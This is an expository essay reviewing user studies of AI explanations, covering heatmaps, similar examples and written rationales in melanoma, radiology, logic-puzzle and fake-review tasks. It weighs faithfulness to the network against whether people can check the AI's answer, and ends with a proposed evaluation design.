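The researchers could tell that Luna was reliable because they could check the outcome exactly. Such a check can often replace the judge. No similar calculation can settle whether a passage supports finding a human rights violation, so a model that judges this still needs to be compared with lawyers.

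## What lay people and experts can judge

Domain experts can judge whether the reason given for a network's decision is a good one, but they can't tell from domain knowledge alone whether the network used it. A lawyer, for example, can judge whether a passage supports finding a violation. Checking whether the network relied on that passage requires tests on the network, such as changing the passage and running the network again.

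An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a program classifies a lesion as melanoma, and the reason given is either an irregular pigment network, which is a recognised sign of melanoma, or a lack of skin grooves, which isn't. Both reasons appeared in the audit of skin-lesion programs.

| Stated reason | The network used it | The network didn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment network | The doctor has some reason to believe the output | The explanation hides what the network did use |
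| Lack of skin grooves | The explanation exposes a fault | The explanation raises a false alarm |

A dermatologist can tell whether an explanation is medically plausible, but not whether it accurately describes how the network reached its decision. An engineer can check that, but can't judge medical plausibility without medical training. A patient usually can't do either, but may still have a firm opinion about whether the explanation is good.

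### Asking which explanation is better

For the 2020 paper *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 opinions from 455 people on a crowdsourcing site. Each question showed an input, a network's prediction and two explanations, and participants chose the explanation they thought was better. They chose similar training examples over the alternative 89.6% of the time for images, 70.9% for audio and 84.8% for recordings of heartbeats. They preferred another method only for short texts, where they chose LIME's highlighted words 70.4% of the time.

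The heartbeat result is hard to interpret. The researchers doubted that the average participant could read such a recording, so the attention-check questions supplied the correct label. Most participants therefore couldn't tell whether the examples resembled the recording in a way that mattered medically, and they had no way to find out what the network had used. They may have found whole recordings easier to compare than coloured segments. The examples were connected to the network, because the program had picked those with the most similar activations, but people might have voted the same way for recordings that merely looked similar.

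*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation with 166 online shoppers. One highlighted the words that led a classifier to call a product review fake or genuine. The other came from ChatGPT, which made its own classification of the review and gave reasons in everyday language, using cues that ten interviewees had said they look for. The shoppers rated ChatGPT's explanations as easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive.

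In one questionnaire item, the researchers asked shoppers which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. The shoppers couldn't have known that the researchers had deliberately not asked ChatGPT to reproduce the classifier's logic. ChatGPT had also classified every review in the study correctly, so the researchers couldn't test whether a persuasive explanation would keep people from noticing a mistake. Naveed and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people make sense of a decision without being faithful. That may be true for a shopper who only wants to know whether a review is fake, but then a high transparency rating shouldn't count as evidence that the explanation shows how the classifier reached its decision.

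People can also be wrong about whether an explanation helped them. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching scientific papers with reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text thought it was helpful, but they made worse decisions. Explanations don't always change how confident people feel. In an experiment by Sun, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the system's verdict and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty.

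### Learning to predict a network

Lay people can sometimes work out what a network uses to make its decisions when researchers test them on it instead of asking for their opinion. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test with 1,150 people. Participants studied 15 pictures with the network's output for each, and some also saw heatmaps. After every five pictures, they predicted the network's output for seven new ones, without heatmaps.

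There were three tasks. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that have no obvious difference in shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the dogs and the foxes, half the pictures were ones the network got wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help. The scores below divide people's accuracy by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so 1 means the heatmaps made no difference:

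| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Masking one patch at a time | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With about 30 people per method, the three best methods for the dogs were reliably better than no explanation, as were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. By the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps of the dogs predicted the network correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who hadn't.

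Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which part of an image mattered to the network, but not what about that part mattered. Someone who sees a highlight on snow can guess that the network relies on snow, but a highlight on a fox's ear could mean that it relies on the ear's length, width or tip. Heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A zoologist might know which differences between the ears are worth considering, but the study didn't test specialists.

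The most faithful heatmaps, according to the deletion score, were often among the least useful. But that score depends heavily on the fill-in value, so this result doesn't prove that faithfulness is unimportant. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from 200 people who tried to predict a model's output using explanations of varying correctness. People whose explanations were 70% correct were 14.6 percentage points less accurate than people whose explanations were fully correct. At 55%, the loss was 16.5 points, which was not meaningfully different from the loss at 70%. At 85%, it was 6.6 points, and the result was inconclusive. So errors in explanations make it harder for people to understand a model, but raising a poor method's correctness from 55% to 70% may not help them.

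### Knowing the subject

Early experiments on decisions mostly compared tasks rather than kinds of people. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 people to predict whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. In the main experiments, each person judged 32 cases, answering once before seeing the model's prediction and again afterward.

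The researchers tested whether four kinds of explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain and trust it only when they should. For predictions about forests, many of the explanations did none of these things. For predictions about defendants, showing how much each feature contributed achieved more of these aims, but counterfactual explanations didn't improve people's trust. Having opinions about crime doesn't make someone an expert on it, though, so familiarity may have helped people make sense of the explanations without enabling them to tell whether a prediction was right. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan et al., 2021) found that AI predictions tended to make people more accurate, but found no conclusive evidence that adding explanations helped further.

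A larger experiment included both lay people and doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 lay people decide whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Each participant saw 12 pictures, and the AI was right about ten of them. This is how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they saw the AI's verdict:

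| Shown with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if they made people follow the AI more often without helping them notice its errors. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a separate model that had to justify the classifier's verdict. In one case, the classifier had called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma. GPT-4V justified the mistaken diagnosis by citing the mole's asymmetry, which is a real warning sign, so a lay person had no obvious reason to object.

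Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice from the AI hardly affected their accuracy, which the researchers attribute to expertise. But the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. The researchers therefore compared them with 320 medical students on the same task. The students were more likely to be "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. But someone who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the disease would also count as deferential, which weakens the evidence that students relied on the AI more.

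*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, *MIT News*) reported that clinicians did best with only a prediction. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .268). The written explanations brought the doctors' confidence more in line with their accuracy. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came before their own diagnosis rather than after it.

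Specialists may benefit more from explanations in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that points out the features dermatologists look for. Clinicians trusted it more and were more confident, but they weren't significantly more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with such explanations than with predictions alone (p = .013). The improvement was unrelated to how experienced the dermatologists said they were.

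Even specialists disagree about whether an explanation is good. When three dermatologists scored the explanations in the study by Xu and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for usefulness, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One expert's approval is therefore limited evidence that an explanation is medically sound, and it is no evidence of how the network reached its decision.

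### Catching the AI's mistakes

The effect of explanations also varies between tasks, even when the participants are similar. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested university students on visual puzzles in which they chose the shape that completes a pattern. In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

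The second experiment had 100 students and an AI that was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. Students who saw a language model's written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw a probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5%. The differences between the types of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), with only 20 students in each group, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models. The result therefore doesn't establish that fluent explanations make mistakes harder to notice.

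To correct an error, students had to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. Students without AI solved only 24.6% of these puzzles, so many who noticed an error would still have chosen another wrong answer. The probabilities may have helped by showing them a second candidate.

The third experiment, with 80 students, used logic questions from the law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time, but written explanations now did best:

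| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed when right | Corrected when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Unlike the lay people judging skin lesions, these students followed good advice more often and also corrected more errors, so the explanations did more than persuade them. However, the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy as for error correction, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. No group answered the logic questions without AI, so the study can't show whether students do better with AI than alone.

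Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to compare with a written question than with a pattern of shapes. The probabilities were also less informative for the logic questions, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already proposed as a general rule that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check whether the AI's answer is correct. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because the maze may have another way out even if the drawn route crosses a wall.

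The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to show where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise is not enough to show that a film review is positive, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

How well people can judge a decision also depends on whether the explanation covers the contrast class, meaning the options the AI didn't choose. Suppose an AI has to say which of three exits is closest, and it draws the route to the one it chose. Fok and Weld expect this to help little, because the reader would still have to find the routes to the other two. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would let the reader compare them.

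One paper sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases neither was true, and in five both were. In the other three, the explanation didn't allow checking but the person and AI together still did better than either alone. They also did so when the person saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

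The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations as checkable or not after the results were public. One of the three unclear cases was a 2021 experiment on logic questions, whose written explanations they classed as impossible to check. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that experiment. Students scored below the AI's own 60% with those explanations, as the rule predicts, but well above it with the language model's. Both sets were written arguments about the same questions, so neither the task nor the format determines whether people can check an answer. Researchers would have to measure this separately, for example by timing how long readers take to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Otherwise, anyone could make the results fit the rule by calling an explanation checkable after seeing that it helped.

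Evidence from radiology fits the rule reasonably well. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 doctors and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant saw every scan without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The marks made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The marks show doctors where to look, and doctors who know what blood looks like on a scan can then check for it there.

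*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports the results of the trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Correct AI advice with marks on the scan multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise a 70% success rate to about 81%. The comparison was with doctors using no AI, so the gain includes the benefit of the prediction as well as the marks. The marks didn't significantly reduce reading time, perhaps because the doctors spent time checking them.

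*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for physicians who read medical images with written advice. Their diagnoses were most accurate when the advice gave step-by-step reasoning. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning gives readers more to check than a list of diagnoses, since they can examine each step.

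### Who can check, and when the AI is better than everyone

Checking an explanation requires knowledge of the task. Fok and Weld note that even checking a route through a maze requires knowing what counts as a valid one. If an explanation mentions a skin lesion's irregular border, a dermatologist can examine the border and disagree, but a lay person may take a slightly uneven edge as confirmation.

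This suggests that explanations help most when people can recognise a right answer but would have trouble finding it themselves. Novices who can't recognise it can gain only by trusting the AI, and experts who would have found it anyway have little to gain. An earlier study by Gaube's group fits this idea. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that marks on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of doctors who weren't radiologists. But the evidence is mixed, because the dermatologists' gains didn't depend on their experience.

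When people can check answers reliably, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, and who can always tell when the AI is right, would reach 82%:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

When people can't check an AI's answer and the AI is more accurate than they are, they usually do best to follow it. An explanation can then raise accuracy just by making them less likely to disagree. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team, so people would have done better still by always accepting the AI's answer.

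The melanoma figures show how much such results depend on the AI. Compared with a confidence score, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would come out ahead with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time:

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58

The AI in that study was right 83% of the time, so written explanations did best on average even though they made its mistakes more harmful. In the head-scan trial, doctors lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, but the AI was right in 80% of cases, so they had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice.

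Fok and Weld think it is unfair to judge people's reliance on an AI by whether the answer turned out to be right. Someone who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly by following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the AI is wrong. This assumes the AI's record still applies. A melanoma program's record may not hold for a new camera or for darker skin, and the output for one patient won't show whether it does.

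Experts can still use explanations to look for faults in the network, rather than to approve individual answers. An AI can be right for a bad reason, so a doctor who rejects every output with a strange explanation will also reject some correct diagnoses. But when the same strange reason appears across hundreds of cases, as with the markers on chest X-rays, there are good grounds for investigating the network. Fok and Weld limit their rule to single decisions and accept that explanations can help find such faults even when they don't help anyone check an answer.

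### What a sound evaluation would combine

To evaluate a melanoma program's explanations, researchers could change the feature named in each one, make an irrelevant change of similar size, and see which affected the network's output more. Separately, several dermatologists who didn't know the program's verdict could judge whether the feature was a good reason to suspect melanoma, and the researchers could report how often the dermatologists disagreed.

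The program's intended users would then make decisions in four groups. One group would work unaided, one would see only the prediction, and one would also see the explanation. The fourth would see an explanation unrelated to the network, like the control maps that Colin and colleagues used. Researchers need the prediction-only group to tell what the explanation added. They would report separate results for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, with more than two wrong cases per person, and then calculate the overall effect at the error rate they expect in the clinic. They could also ask which explanations people liked, since people are unlikely to use a program they dislike, but they would report those answers separately.

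The doctors should also see some explanations that make medical sense but don't describe how the network reached its decision. If they diagnose equally well with those, the explanations are helping them look at the lesion rather than understand the program. That may be all a doctor needs to diagnose a patient, but a hospital that wants to know whether the program will work with a new camera also needs the tests on the network.
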